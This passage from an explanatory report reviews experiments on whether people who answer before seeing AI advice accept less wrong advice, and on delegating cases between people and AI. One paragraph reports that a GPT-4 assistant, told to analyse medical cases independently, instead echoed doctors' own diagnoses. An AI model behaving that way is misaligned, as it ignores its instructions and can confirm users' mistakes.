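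### Why independent errors matter

Combining two judgements is most useful when their errors differ. Suppose an applicant can afford to borrow $30,000. Clara alone would estimate $22,000, and the AI estimates $36,000. The average is $29,000, which is only $1,000 off. If Clara sees the AI's figure first and estimates $33,000 instead, the average becomes $34,500. Her estimate is now more accurate, but the average is less accurate because both estimates are too high.

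The same thing happens over many files. If two judges are equally accurate and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the typical error of their average is

error of the average = error of one judge × √((1 + r) ÷ 2)

where r is the correlation between their errors. If each judge is typically off by $10,000 and their errors are unrelated (r = 0), their average is off by about $7,100. If early advice raises r to 0.8, it is off by about $9,500, so the second opinion has become almost worthless.

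The calorie estimates show how much combining people's opinions can improve accuracy when they do not influence one another. Single estimates were off by 91.2 calories on average, averages of two by 74.1 and averages of six by 55.2. If the students' errors had been completely unrelated, averaging six estimates would have reduced the error to about 37 calories. Many students must therefore have shared some errors, even though they answered separately.

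Yes/no answers can't be averaged, but disagreement can act as a warning. When Clara answered first, she and the AI disagreed on 34 files, including 12 of the 20 on which the AI was wrong. If early advice had drawn her to the AI's answer on half of those 34 files, equally often whether the AI was right or wrong, her disagreement would have flagged only 6 of its 20 errors. On the other 14 errors, she would have agreed with the AI and might have mistaken that agreement for confirmation.

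The person can also influence the adviser. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024) show in *The inclusion of anchors when seeking advice* that people who mention their own number when they ask for advice gain less from averaging the two answers, because the adviser's answer then shares some of their errors. In *What's Accessible Is Expressible* (2025), the same researchers argue that people who think first are more likely to make this mistake because they have a view ready to share. When the adviser is a language model, this influence produces the false confirmation that Chappidi and colleagues warn about.

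### Opposite predictions

Answering first protects the independence of the person's judgement, but the person may then give that judgement too much weight. Rader and colleagues recommend forming an opinion before seeking advice. For statistical forecasts, Harvey (2005), in *Relative Merits of Different Ways of Combining Judgment with Statistical Forecasts*, recommends starting from the statistical forecast and adjusting it, rather than making one's own forecast first and then revising it. Koehler and Beauregard also suggest that early advice could improve accuracy by influencing people without their noticing, which would offset their attachment to their own views.

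The table sets out what each explanation predicts if a bank moves from a one-step flow to a two-step flow.

| Explanation | Effect of answering first | When the effect should be largest |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring on the advice | People follow less advice, right or wrong | The advice is far from what the person would have thought |
| Pushing away from the advice | People follow more advice | The answer is a number and the advice is unsurprising |
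| Extra weight on one's own answer | People follow less advice, or as much as before if they form an opinion anyway | The AI gives no reasons |
| Commitment | People follow less advice, right or wrong | Other people can see both answers |
| Effort of reopening the case | People follow less advice, right or wrong | The case takes long to review |
| Closer study of the case | People follow less wrong advice, and may follow more right advice. If study only makes them firmer, they follow less of both | The case contains clues to the AI's errors |

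An experiment can test these predictions by measuring what share of right advice and what share of wrong advice people follow in each flow. Anchoring, commitment and effort also predict a fall in acceptance of wrong advice, so that fall alone does not show closer study. Nor does it guarantee better decisions. If the AI is right 80% of the time, right advice is four times as common as wrong advice, so accuracy improves only if answering first lowers acceptance of wrong advice by more than four percentage points for each point it lowers acceptance of right advice.

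## Does answering first make people accept less wrong advice?

The evidence so far does not show that answering first reliably makes people accept less wrong advice. Experiments have directly compared one-step and two-step flows for decisions about meals, X-rays, criminal cases, loans and students' prospects. In one of these experiments, people who answered first accepted more wrong advice. In others they accepted somewhat less, but the difference was either small enough to be due to chance or came from an analysis that combined answering first with other designs. Some studies that later papers cite on this question did not measure acceptance of wrong advice.

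### Three ways to slow people down

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), the experiment that did most to suggest a benefit, tested answering first as one of three "cognitive forcing functions", interruptions meant to make people think at the moment of decision. It showed photographs of meals to 199 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. For each meal, participants had to choose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it missed that ingredient and suggested removing one that contained few carbohydrates.

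The three forcing designs were a two-step flow, one in which participants had to click a button to see the advice, and one in which they waited 30 seconds for it while the screen showed a message that the AI was processing the image. Two comparison designs showed the advice and an explanation immediately, and one of these also showed the AI's confidence when that confidence was low. Some participants worked without any AI. The table gives the results for meals on which the AI was wrong.

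| Response to meals on which the AI was wrong | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the AI's wrong ingredient | 64% | 48% | – |
| Removed the right ingredient | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Accepted the AI's whole suggestion | 30% | 26% | – |
| Got the whole decision right | 3% | 9% | 18% |

Over-reliance on the choice of ingredient fell from 64% to 48%, a statistically significant drop, but the fall from 30% to 26% for the whole decision was not significant. The rates for the choice of ingredient are much higher because many participants removed the wrong ingredient, as the AI advised, but then chose a replacement other than its first suggestion. They count as over-relying on the choice of ingredient but not on the whole decision.

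The 48% in the middle column pools all three forcing designs, so it does not show the effect of answering first by itself. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the designs. The measure is also harder to interpret for the on-request design because it counts every match with wrong advice. A participant who never clicked the button but happened to choose the same wrong ingredient would count as over-relying on advice they had not seen.

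Across all meals, participants removed the right ingredient 57% of the time in the forcing designs and 56% of the time when the advice came immediately. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, these averages imply that when the advice was right, participants were right about 67% of the time in the forcing designs and 72% with immediate advice. Accuracy in the forcing designs was therefore about 5 percentage points lower when the advice was right and 19 points higher when it was wrong. These differences nearly cancelled out overall because right advice was three times as common.

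The designs also worked better for people who enjoy mental effort, which participants rated in a short questionnaire. Among those who scored above the median, the share who removed the AI's wrong ingredient fell from 77% to 57%. Among the rest it fell from 50% to 37%, which was not a significant change. The high scorers followed more wrong advice to begin with, perhaps because the others made more mistakes of their own that the AI had not suggested.

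### Radiologists who kept their first answers

Fogliato and colleagues compared the two flows with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist examined 40 X-rays of dogs and recorded which of 33 findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's output alongside the image, and eight saw it only after giving provisional answers. The AI gave a confidence level for each finding and flagged those at 60% or more with a red triangle. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority view of 10 to 13 radiologists who had labelled the same images earlier.

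Final answers matched the AI on 91% of findings in the one-step flow and 89% in the two-step flow. High agreement was easy to reach because most findings are absent from most dogs and the form was set to "no" at the start. A radiologist who left the form unchanged would have matched the AI on 89% of findings and been right on 93%, more than either group got right.

Flagged findings are more informative. Radiologists in the one-step flow recorded 71% of them as present, compared with 65% for those in the two-step flow. But only about half of the flags were right, so following more of them was not clearly better. The percentages also don't show how many of these findings the radiologists would have noticed without the flags.

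Fogliato and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design to isolate the effect of the flag, comparing findings just above and just below the 60% cut-off. Confidence scores of 59% and 60% are almost the same, but only a finding with the higher score gets a red triangle. If radiologists record findings just above the cut-off much more often than those just below it, the triangle is the likely reason.

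| AI's confidence in the finding | Flag shown | Recorded as present, one-step | Recorded as present, two-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55–59% | No | 20% | 25% |
| 60–65% | Yes | 48% | 40% |

The researchers estimated a jump at the cut-off of 24 percentage points in the one-step flow and 11 in the two-step flow, after allowing for the gradual rise with the AI's confidence. The method doesn't require initial answers, so it works in a one-step flow. But it measures influence only near the cut-off and leaves out the influence of the confidence level itself, which the radiologists saw for every finding.

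The difference between the two jumps is more trustworthy than either jump alone. After seeing the flags, radiologists in the two-step flow added only 47 (about 4%) of the flagged findings they judged, so part of their 11-point jump may come from real differences between the findings on either side of the cut-off. Both groups examined the same X-rays, so those differences should affect both jumps equally, leaving about 13 points as the extra influence of showing the flags early.

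The two-step group changed 70 of its 10,560 answers, about 5% of those that disagreed with the AI. These changes made very little difference to the errors. On the findings where the researchers expected experts to agree most, and where the correct answer was therefore most certain, radiologists accepted 38% of the wrong advice in the one-step flow and 34% in the two-step flow. The standard errors were 2 and 4 points, so the gap could easily be chance, and the researchers singled out these findings only after seeing their results.

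On the same findings, the radiologists rejected 4% of the right advice in the one-step flow and 6% in the two-step flow. The AI was right about 94% of findings overall. If it was right about as often on these findings, the two-point decline on right advice lost far more correct answers than the four-point improvement on wrong advice gained. Across all findings, accuracy was 91% in the one-step flow and 90% in the two-step flow, but the experiment was too small to detect a difference that small.

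A smaller experiment on breast ultrasound also suggests that early advice has more influence. Health Imaging's *Is a sequential or independent decision-support AI workflow more effective?* reports that Barinov and colleagues had three radiologists review 500 images in both flows. The radiologists departed less from their unaided assessments when they saw the advice after a first reading than when they saw it with the image. This result concerns advice in general, so it does not show whether answering first made them better at resisting wrong advice. Lay people may respond differently. Fogliato and colleagues mention an earlier experiment with lay participants, by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), that found neither anchoring nor a difference in performance between the flows.

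### An experiment in which over-reliance rose

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Not All Trust is the Same*. Their participants, recruited online, imagined working in a university's student support office. They saw the grades, exam record, family background and fee payments of 15 real students from a Portuguese dataset and predicted whether each would graduate or drop out. An AI with predetermined answers was right about 11 of the 15. Of the 298 people who completed the study, 152 used a one-step flow and 146 used a two-step flow. About half of each group also saw an explanation that highlighted the three facts that best fitted the AI's prediction.

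People who answered first accepted more wrong advice. Their odds of accepting it were an estimated 1.6 times as high as in a one-step flow (0.46 in log-odds, p = .001). Hypothetically, if people in a one-step flow accepted 40 of every 100 wrong predictions, people who answered first would accept about 51. Overall agreement with the AI also seemed to rise, though less clearly (p = .06).

Spillner and colleagues had reason to expect a fall, since they read the meal experiment as evidence that a two-step flow reduces over-reliance. They suggest that participants who had already put time into a case became more open to the AI's view of it. They did not test this, and their measure leaves room for another possibility. This is over-reliance in the broad sense, so it includes people's own initial mistakes. In a two-step flow, the total has two parts:

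share of wrong advice accepted = m + (1 − m) × s

Here m is the share of wrong advice that people's initial answers already matched, and s is the share of the remaining cases in which they switched to it. Participants' initial answers were wrong 33% of the time, and they switched in 35% of all initial disagreements. If both figures held for the four students about whom the AI was wrong, people would have accepted 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.35 = 56% of the wrong advice, and in more than half of those cases they would have made the same mistake before seeing it. Knowing m and s for those four students would show how much of the two-step group's over-reliance the advice caused.

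The evidence on wrong advice also comes from only four students, and every participant saw the same four errors. Having 298 participants makes the estimate for those errors precise, but doesn't show that it holds for other errors. The statistical model accounts for some students being harder to judge than others, but not for the order of answers having a different effect from one student to another.

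### Judgements before and after wrong advice

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) initially seems to provide much stronger evidence for answering first. Its task is modelled on RisCanvi, a system used in Catalonia to rate prisoners' risk of reoffending. Officials there see the system's rating before they confirm or change it, and they reportedly change it only 3.2% of the time.

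In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements in three criminal cases and judged whether the probability of guilt was high, medium or low. A simulated AI gave a rating that fitted the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. People in one group saw the rating, confirmed or modified it, and then gave their own judgement with the rating no longer on the screen. Those in the other group gave their own judgement first and then confirmed or modified the rating.

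In the case with wrong advice, 66% of the people who judged first gave the right answer before seeing the advice, compared with 37% of those who saw the advice before answering. This gap measures how much damage the advice did compared with no advice. It doesn't show whether answering first protects people once they see the advice.

| Case with wrong advice | Advice first (76 people) | Own judgement first (74 people) |
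|---|---|---|
| Own judgement right | 28 (37%), after the advice | 49 (66%), before the advice |
| Right when confirming or modifying the rating | 26 (34%) | 32 (43%) |
| Ended on the AI's wrong rating when confirming or modifying it | 15 (20%) | 10 (14%) |

For final decisions, the gap between the first row (37%) and the second (43%) is six points, which could easily be chance. The group that judged first also had fewer people who ended on the AI's wrong rating, but Agudo and colleagues considered that difference too small to analyse further.

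The same table shows that counting accepted advice can miss some of its influence. Among the people who judged first, the number with the right answer fell from 49 to 32 after they saw the wrong rating, so at least 17 people abandoned a right answer. Only ten people in the group ended on the AI's rating, so at least seven must have moved from the right answer to "medium", which the experimenters did not count as compliance.

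A second experiment, with 260 Spanish speakers, used nine cases with clearer evidence and a scale from 0 to 100. When the statements pointed to innocence and the AI suggested guilt, people who had not yet seen the AI's rating put the probability of guilt at 18 on average, compared with 28 among people who had seen it. This again compares no advice with wrong advice, but it shows that advice can move judgements in the wrong direction even on easy cases.

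### Higher scores, but from what?

The largest comparison, and the closest to Clara's work, is in Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*. People on Mechanical Turk predicted either whether borrowers would default or whether defendants released before trial would be rearrested or miss their court date. Each participant read 40 short profiles and estimated the risk from 0% to 100%, in steps of 10. In the court task, 200 people saw the AI's estimate with the profile and 186 gave an answer before seeing it. In the lending task, the groups had 124 and 131 people, respectively.

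The AI and the participants both gave probabilities, so no single piece of advice was simply right or wrong. If three in ten borrowers in a group default, 30% is a reasonable estimate for each of them, whether or not that borrower defaults. Green and Chen therefore scored each prediction as 1 − (prediction − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a default and 0 for repayment. A 30% estimate scores 0.91 if the borrower repays and 0.51 if the borrower defaults.

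| Average score | Court task | Lending task |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Two-step flow, initial answers | 0.772 | 0.799 |
| One-step flow | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Two-step flow, final answers | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| AI alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

People scored best in both tasks when they answered first, but they still scored below the AI alone. The advantage over the one-step flow was small but statistically significant (p = .041 and p = .019).

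In the table, the two-step group's initial answers were almost as good as the one-step group's final answers, even though people gave them before seeing the AI's estimate for that profile. The initial answers already had roughly 70% of the two-step group's advantage over people without AI. Green and Chen conclude that the AI's earlier estimates had trained participants. In the court task, initial answers improved gradually over the 40 profiles, and in the lending task they improved sharply after the first. These answers therefore do not show what people would have predicted without ever using the AI.

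The higher scores also don't mean that participants got better at spotting poor advice. In the two-step flow, people gave the AI's estimates no more weight when those estimates were more accurate. In both tasks, they even tended to rate the AI as more accurate when it had performed worse on the profiles they saw.

Answering first did seem to reduce racial bias. In the court task, AI estimates that were higher than people's own raised people's estimates more for black defendants than for white ones. The gap in the AI's influence, calculated like the weight of advice, was 0.38 in the one-step flow and 0.07 in the two-step flow. However, the baselines differed. Green and Chen measured influence from the average answer of people without AI in the one-step flow, and from each person's own initial answer in the two-step flow.

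The study's other measure of bias uses the same baseline in both flows. It compares how far people's final estimates were above or below the AI's for black defendants and for white defendants. The difference fell from 2.3 percentage points in the one-step flow to 0.6 in the two-step flow, so the reduction in bias does not depend on the mismatch in baselines.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, compared the two orders using a customised version of the language model GPT-4. Seventy American doctors worked through up to six written cases each, listing possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, a final diagnosis and the next steps. Twenty-seven consulted the AI from the start, and 43 answered with ordinary resources, such as medical reference sites, before consulting it. Other doctors graded the answers without knowing which group had produced them.

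Doctors who answered first scored 75% before consulting the AI and 82% after. Those who used the AI first scored 85%, which was not significantly different from 82%. The AI alone scored 87%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts a doctor would act on, doctors who used the AI first scored about nine percentage points higher than those who answered first (p = .026). In the group that answered first, consulting the AI raised these scores in 52 cases and lowered them in 12.

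The scores do not measure how often doctors accepted wrong suggestions, and the order of answers was not the only difference. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. The researchers had instructed the model to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but it did not seem to do so. In a sample of 29 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time. When the model had not seen a doctor's answers, its list included all three of a doctor's diagnoses for the same case only 3% of the time. The doctors who answered first therefore received different advice, and some of it may have confirmed their mistakes.

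### Why the results conflict

Only four of these studies report how often people accepted wrong advice, and the table shows how little their figures have in common.

| | Participants | How often the AI was right | Wrong advice accepted, advice first | Wrong advice accepted, answer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues | Online workers | 75% | 64% for the ingredient, 30% for the whole decision | 48% and 26%, pooled with two other designs |
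| Fogliato and colleagues | Veterinary radiologists | 94% | 38% on the clearest findings | 34% |
| Agudo and colleagues, first experiment | Lay people | 2 of 3 cases | 20% | 14% |
| Spillner and colleagues | Lay people | 11 of 15 cases | – | Odds 1.6 times as high as with advice first |

All four studies use the broad sense of over-reliance, the only one available in a one-step flow, but they differ in what counts as a match. On a three-point scale, a partial move towards wrong advice is not counted, and a task with two linked choices produces two figures. These differences help explain why one study reports 14% and another 64%, but not why the radiologists and the people judging students moved in opposite directions, because both tasks had yes/no answers. However, the radiologists' result is imprecise enough to be compatible with a small increase, so the two results may conflict less than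 they appear to.

Expertise is a possible explanation, but it is a guess, because none of the comparisons gave both flows to experts and lay people on the same task. The radiologists changed about 5% of the answers that conflicted with the AI's, whereas the lay people judging students switched in 35% of disagreements. If experts are sure of their first answers, answering first may make them less likely to accept advice, whether it is good or bad. But the doctors in the language-model trial and the orthopaedists who looked at spine X-rays in the study by Campagner and colleagues often revised their work. The radiologists also had 33 answers to reconsider for each image, which may have discouraged them from revisiting any.

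Spillner and colleagues propose that a two-step flow improves performance in some studies because it increases agreement with an AI that is more accurate than the people using it. Green and Chen's results partly fit this, since the groups that matched the AI's estimate more often also scored higher. But the veterinary AI was also more accurate than the radiologists, and answering first made them agree with it less. The AI's relative accuracy can explain why more agreement leads to better scores, but not why answering first increases agreement in one study and reduces it in another. Explaining that difference would take an experiment that varied both the AI's relative accuracy and the order.

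Studies have tested the effect of stakes only indirectly. Fogliato and colleagues found that early flags mattered mostly for findings that were not dangerous to the animal. Radiologists recorded 76% of these flagged findings in the one-step flow and 65% in the two-step flow. For flagged findings that needed immediate care, the figures were 67% and 65%. The radiologists may have looked harder when more was at stake, but they knew that their answers would not affect any dog's treatment. The researchers also added this comparison after seeing the results. The participants who judged students received a flat fee and faced no consequences. Spillner and colleagues point out that careless participants would probably copy the advice in a one-step flow and keep their first answer in a two-step flow, so carelessness would have made the two-step flow lower over-reliance rather than raise it.

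Of these factors, only explanations have been varied together with the order in an experiment. Spillner and colleagues found that answering first increased over-reliance whether or not people saw an explanation, with no significant difference between the two. This suggests that explanations are not the source of the conflict, at least for explanations like these, which highlighted facts in favour of the AI's prediction even when it was wrong and so gave people little help in noticing an error.

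People may not have read the explanations closely in any case. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), the same team looked only at two-step data, and also covered explanations in text and bar charts. Participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's output in 45% of cases. For some later participants, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one explanation, and 87% of those who had passed an ordinary attention check missed it. All of them had already answered that case correctly, and the AI agreed with them. People spent a little over half as long on their second decision when the AI agreed with their first as when it disagreed. They may therefore pay least attention to an explanation when they and the AI have made the same mistake.

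### What people said about trust

Reported trust was a poor guide to over-reliance in the student experiment. Participants filled in a shortened version of Madsen and Gregor's questionnaire at the end, and their average trust was 3.2 on a five-point scale. Trust had a correlation of only .25 with the agreement rate and with the switch rate, so differences in trust account for about 6% of the differences in each. The agreement rate and the switch rate had a correlation of .70 with each other.

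The order of answers had no overall effect on trust, but it changed how trust related to explanations.

| Average reported trust, from 1 to 5 | One-step | Two-step |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 3.25 | 3.20 |
| With explanations | 3.09 | 3.34 |

Explanations went with higher trust in the two-step flow and lower trust in the one-step flow, so researchers who each ran only one of the flows would reach opposite conclusions. Spillner and colleagues suggest that such differences may help explain why earlier research on explanations and trust is so contradictory. One possible reason for the difference is that people who have already worked through a student's grades find it reassuring when the AI highlights the same ones, but the experiment did not test this.

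Knowledge of the subject had a similar effect. People who felt they knew enough about universities reported more trust in the two-step flow, while those who didn't reported more in the one-step flow. Those with little knowledge trusted the AI less overall but followed its advice just as often. A bank that used a trust questionnaire to choose which officers to warn about over-reliance could easily pick the wrong ones.

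### Time, usefulness and rejected good advice

The evidence is mixed on whether answering first takes longer. The median time per X-ray was 152 seconds in the one-step flow and 139 in the two-step flow, with wide variation between radiologists. The doctors using a language model took 57 seconds longer per case when they answered first, but the difference was not significant. When Everett and colleagues excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds and became significant. In the student experiment, whole sessions averaged 13.8 minutes in the one-step flow and 16.4 in the two-step flow.

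People can also feel that a flow is slow when it isn't. Radiologists who answered first rated the AI 2.5 out of 7 for making them faster, compared with 4.2 among those who saw its flags first. They found its help useful for 17% of images, compared with 36%, although that difference could be due to chance. Possibly they learned nothing new from a flag on a finding they had already recorded, while radiologists who saw the flag first may have credited the AI with findings they would have made anyway. By contrast, more than 90% of the doctors in each group said they would use the language model in their daily work.

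The radiologists who saw the advice first were also more likely to want a colleague's opinion when they recorded a finding that the AI had not flagged. They wanted one 11% of the time, compared with 6% in the two-step flow. For critical findings, the rates were 22% and 9%. Some radiologists never asked for a second opinion, so these averages depend on a few people. Still, they suggest that people who have already committed to an answer may be less inclined to check it when the AI disagrees.

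In the meal experiment, the forcing designs helped participants who enjoy mental effort the most, but these participants also liked the designs least. Their trust in the AI was 3.56 out of 5 with the forcing designs and 3.89 with immediate advice, and their wish to use the system frequently was lower by a similar amount. The other participants rated the two kinds of design about equally. If a bank let its officers choose their own flow, those who would gain the most from answering first might therefore choose not to.

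The drawback that matters most for accuracy is that people reject more right advice, and its effect grows as the AI improves. The forcing designs raised the share of right ingredient choices by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 points when the AI was right. With an AI that was right 75% of the time, the net gain was about 1 percentage point (0.25 × 19 − 0.75 × 5). If people reacted in the same way to an AI that was right 90% of the time, there would be a net loss of 2.6 points (0.10 × 19 − 0.90 × 5). A two-step flow that helped Clara's bank slightly with its present AI could therefore lower accuracy after an upgrade, even if it prevented the same share of the new AI's errors.

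## What is appropriate reliance when cases are handed over, sorted or supervised?

In one-step and two-step flows, Clara and the AI both judge every file, and she relies on the AI by following its advice. Many workplaces divide the files instead. Clara might consult the AI only about difficult applications, or hand it the files she finds hardest. The bank might let the AI choose which files reach her, or let it decide every file while she watches for mistakes. She can then rely on the AI without seeing any advice, and the bank's records lack answers needed to calculate measures such as RAIR and RSR.

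| Flow | Reliance decision | What to measure | Missing answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request | Whether to ask, then whether to follow | How often people ask when they would be wrong, and when they would be right | The person's own view of the cases they asked about |
| The person delegates | Which cases to hand over | Both sides' accuracy on the cases handed over and on the cases kept | The person's answers on the cases handed over, and the AI's on the rest |
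| The AI sorts | Which cases the organisation lets the AI decide | The same two comparisons, and the time saved | The person's answers on the AI's cases |
| The person supervises | Which of the AI's decisions to stop | Share of AI errors stopped, and share of right decisions overturned | What the person would have decided alone, and often the truth about decisions nobody questioned |

### Asking for advice

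Suppose Clara and her colleagues see the AI's prediction only if they click a button. They decide first whether to request it and then whether to follow it. One colleague requests it for 30 of 100 files and follows it on 27. Another requests it for 90 of 100 and follows it on 54. The first follows 90% of the predictions she sees and the second only 60%, but the second follows the AI on twice as many files. The first colleague's rate may be so high because she requests a prediction only when she has no firm view of her own.

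Whether the officer should ask the AI depends on how sure she already is. Let c be the probability that her yes/no answer is right and p the probability that the AI's is, and suppose their errors are unrelated. They disagree either when she is right and the AI is wrong, which has probability c × (1 − p), or when she is wrong and the AI is right, which has probability (1 − c) × p. Switching to the AI's answer when they disagree makes her more likely to be right only if the second probability is larger, which simplifies to p > c.

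If an AI is right 80% of the time, an officer who is 95% sure of her answer should keep it even if the AI disagrees, because she would still have an 83% chance of being right. Asking the AI cannot change her decision, so it wastes her time. An officer who is 60% sure should adopt the AI's answer, and asking raises her chance of being right by 20 percentage points. If a mistake costs the bank $1,000, that advice is worth $200, and she should ask unless asking costs more. Asking would be worthwhile in more cases if the AI also gave its confidence or its reasons, since these might justify changing even an answer the officer is 95% sure of.

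A suitable measure of the first decision therefore compares how often people ask for help when they would be wrong with how often they ask when they would be right. Suppose Clara records an answer for each file before choosing whether to ask, and gets 30 wrong and 70 right. If she asks about 24 of the wrong answers and 21 of the right ones, she seeks help on 80% of her mistakes and 30% of her right answers, so she has a fair sense of when she needs it.

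If the software does not require an initial answer, the bank has her unaided judgement only on the 55 files she did not ask about. The other 45 are the files she was least sure of. She was right on 49 of the 55, or 89%, so an analyst who estimated her skill from these files would put it far above her true 70%. The bank can still run the AI on every file and store its predictions, including the ones she did not ask to see.

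People may ask for AI support for reasons that have little to do with doubt. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, describe PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German breast-screening sites. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and for each one, they individually chose whether to use viewing software with AI support or their ordinary software. The worklist already showed which mammograms the AI had tagged as normal. Some radiologists read the tagged mammograms in the AI viewer, then went back to their ordinary software for the rest.

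These radiologists tended to use the AI on women it had cleared, for two practical reasons. For part of the study, the AI viewer could not enlarge all four images of a patient at once, and meetings about suspicious cases ran more smoothly if everyone had used the same software. The two groups of mammograms were therefore not comparable, so the researchers had to abandon their original analysis. They instead adjusted the figures for the AI's tag and for which radiologists had read the images.

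| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, as recorded | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, as recorded | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

There were 16% more recalls with the AI in the recorded figures, but slightly fewer after adjustment. The adjustment could miss other reasons for choosing the AI viewer, although a check with a placebo in place of the AI found almost no remaining difference. A raw comparison of cases with and without a request for help can easily get even the direction of an effect wrong.

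### Handing over a case

Now suppose Clara can give a whole file to the AI, which decides it without her seeing the answer. She hands over 40 of her 100 files and judges the other 60 herself.

| | Clara right | AI right |
|---|---|---|
| 40 files handed over | 24 (not recorded) | 36 |
| 60 files kept | 46 | 44 (not recorded) |
| All 100 files | 70 | 80 |

The AI gets 36 of its files right and Clara gets 46 of hers right, so the team scores 82%, compared with 70% for Clara alone and 80% for the AI alone. The team beats Clara alone only because of the files she handed over, where the AI gets 36 right and she would have got 24. The team beats the AI alone only because of the files she kept, where she gets 46 right and the AI would have got 44. Complementary performance requires both differences to be positive, so together they are more useful measures than the delegation rate of 40%.

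If Clara had picked the 40 files at random, she could have expected to get 42 of the other 60 right, and the AI 32 of its 40, for a total of 74%. Her choice of files therefore added 8 percentage points. She could have gained more, because she, the AI or both would have been right on 92 of the 100 files.

Clara sees no advice that she could wrongly accept, so the closest equivalent to over-reliance here is handing over a file that she was more likely than the AI to judge correctly. One error by the AI does not prove that she did this. If the AI is right on 90% of files of some kind and Clara on 60%, handing over such a file is sensible even if the AI gets it wrong. An analyst therefore has to judge her choices over groups of similar files.

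The half of the table that the bank records is misleading by itself. The AI has been right on 90% of its files and Clara on 77% of hers, but she handed over files that suited the AI. On the files she kept, the AI would have been right only 73% of the time, so a manager who gave it every file because of its higher recorded accuracy would lower accuracy on those files.

The bank can easily fill in the AI's missing answers by running it in the background on the 60 files. To fill in Clara's, the bank would have to return a random sample of the handed-over files to her without showing her the AI's decisions. Even then, she might take less care over files she hadn't wanted to handle.

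To delegate well, people need to know which cases they are likely to get wrong, and the evidence on whether they do is discouraging. In *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2022), people and an AI classified images, a task at which the AI was better. The team outperformed the AI alone when the AI chose which images to pass to people, even if the people were poor at the task, but not when people chose which images to pass to the AI.

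Participants handed over the wrong images because they misjudged their own abilities, not because they disliked the AI. They seemed to appreciate its help and followed a consistent strategy. If Clara's feeling of certainty were unrelated to her accuracy, she would do no better than the 74% expected from a random choice, however sensibly she acted on that feeling. The review *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025) cites evidence that people who know more about AI delegate in line with their assessments, but this helps only if those assessments are right.

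### When the AI sorts the cases

A system can also learn to make the assignment, an approach that computer scientists call learning to defer. From past cases it estimates how likely the AI and the person each are to be right on a new one, and it gives the case to the person only if their advantage justifies the cost of their time:

P(person right) − P(AI right) > cost of the person's time ÷ cost of a mistake

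If an officer's review costs $50 and a mistake costs $1,000, handing a file to an officer is worthwhile only if the officer's chance of being right is more than 5 percentage points higher than the AI's. A file stays with the AI if the AI has an 80% chance of being right and an officer has an 83% chance, but goes to an officer if those chances are 60% and 75%.

A simpler system might pass officers every file on which the AI has low confidence. This would be a mistake for files on which the AI is right 60% of the time and officers only 55%. To avoid such mistakes, the system needs estimates of officers' accuracy on every kind of file. But once it is running, officers judge only the files it sends them, so its estimates for the others become out of date.

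In this flow, the bank makes the reliance decision when it adopts the rule, and the officer makes none. An appropriate level of reliance is therefore a property of the rule, not of the officer's behaviour. The officer may still benefit. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* summarises an experiment by Hemmer and colleagues (2023), which found that people performed better and were more satisfied when an AI delegated cases to them, whether or not they knew it was doing so. A rule that works well should improve performance somewhat, since it gives people the cases that suit them. Their accuracy on those cases is then weak evidence of how they would do on a random set.

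### Assigning cases instead of assisting with them

The rule raises the question of whether the person who receives a case should also see the AI's assessment of it. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that radiologists usually should not. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone or with an AI's estimated probability of each disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers treated the combined opinion of five specialists as the correct answer, because many chest conditions have no definitive test, and where one exists, doctors order it only for some patients.

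In one version of the experiment, 33 radiologists each saw the same patients under all four conditions, at least two weeks apart. The researchers could therefore compare how each radiologist judged a case with and without the AI, and nobody had to give an answer and then immediately reconsider it. The gap seems to have been long enough, because estimates did not drift towards AI predictions from earlier sessions.

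The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When they saw its predictions, the average gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%, but their accuracy did not improve on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and reduced it when the AI was unsure. Seeing the patient's history improved the radiologists' average accuracy by 4%.

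Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes, which they describe with a model of how radiologists update their beliefs:

log odds of final belief = b × evidence from the AI + d × log odds of own belief

Someone who combined the two perfectly would have b and d both equal to 1. The model that best fitted the radiologists had a b of 0.26 and a d of 0.87, so they gave the AI too little weight. Suppose a radiologist thinks a disease is 50% likely, and the AI's prediction is nine times as common among patients who have the disease as among those who don't. If her own reading had nothing in common with the AI's, she should now be 90% sure that the patient has the disease. With a b of 0.26, she would be only about 64% sure.

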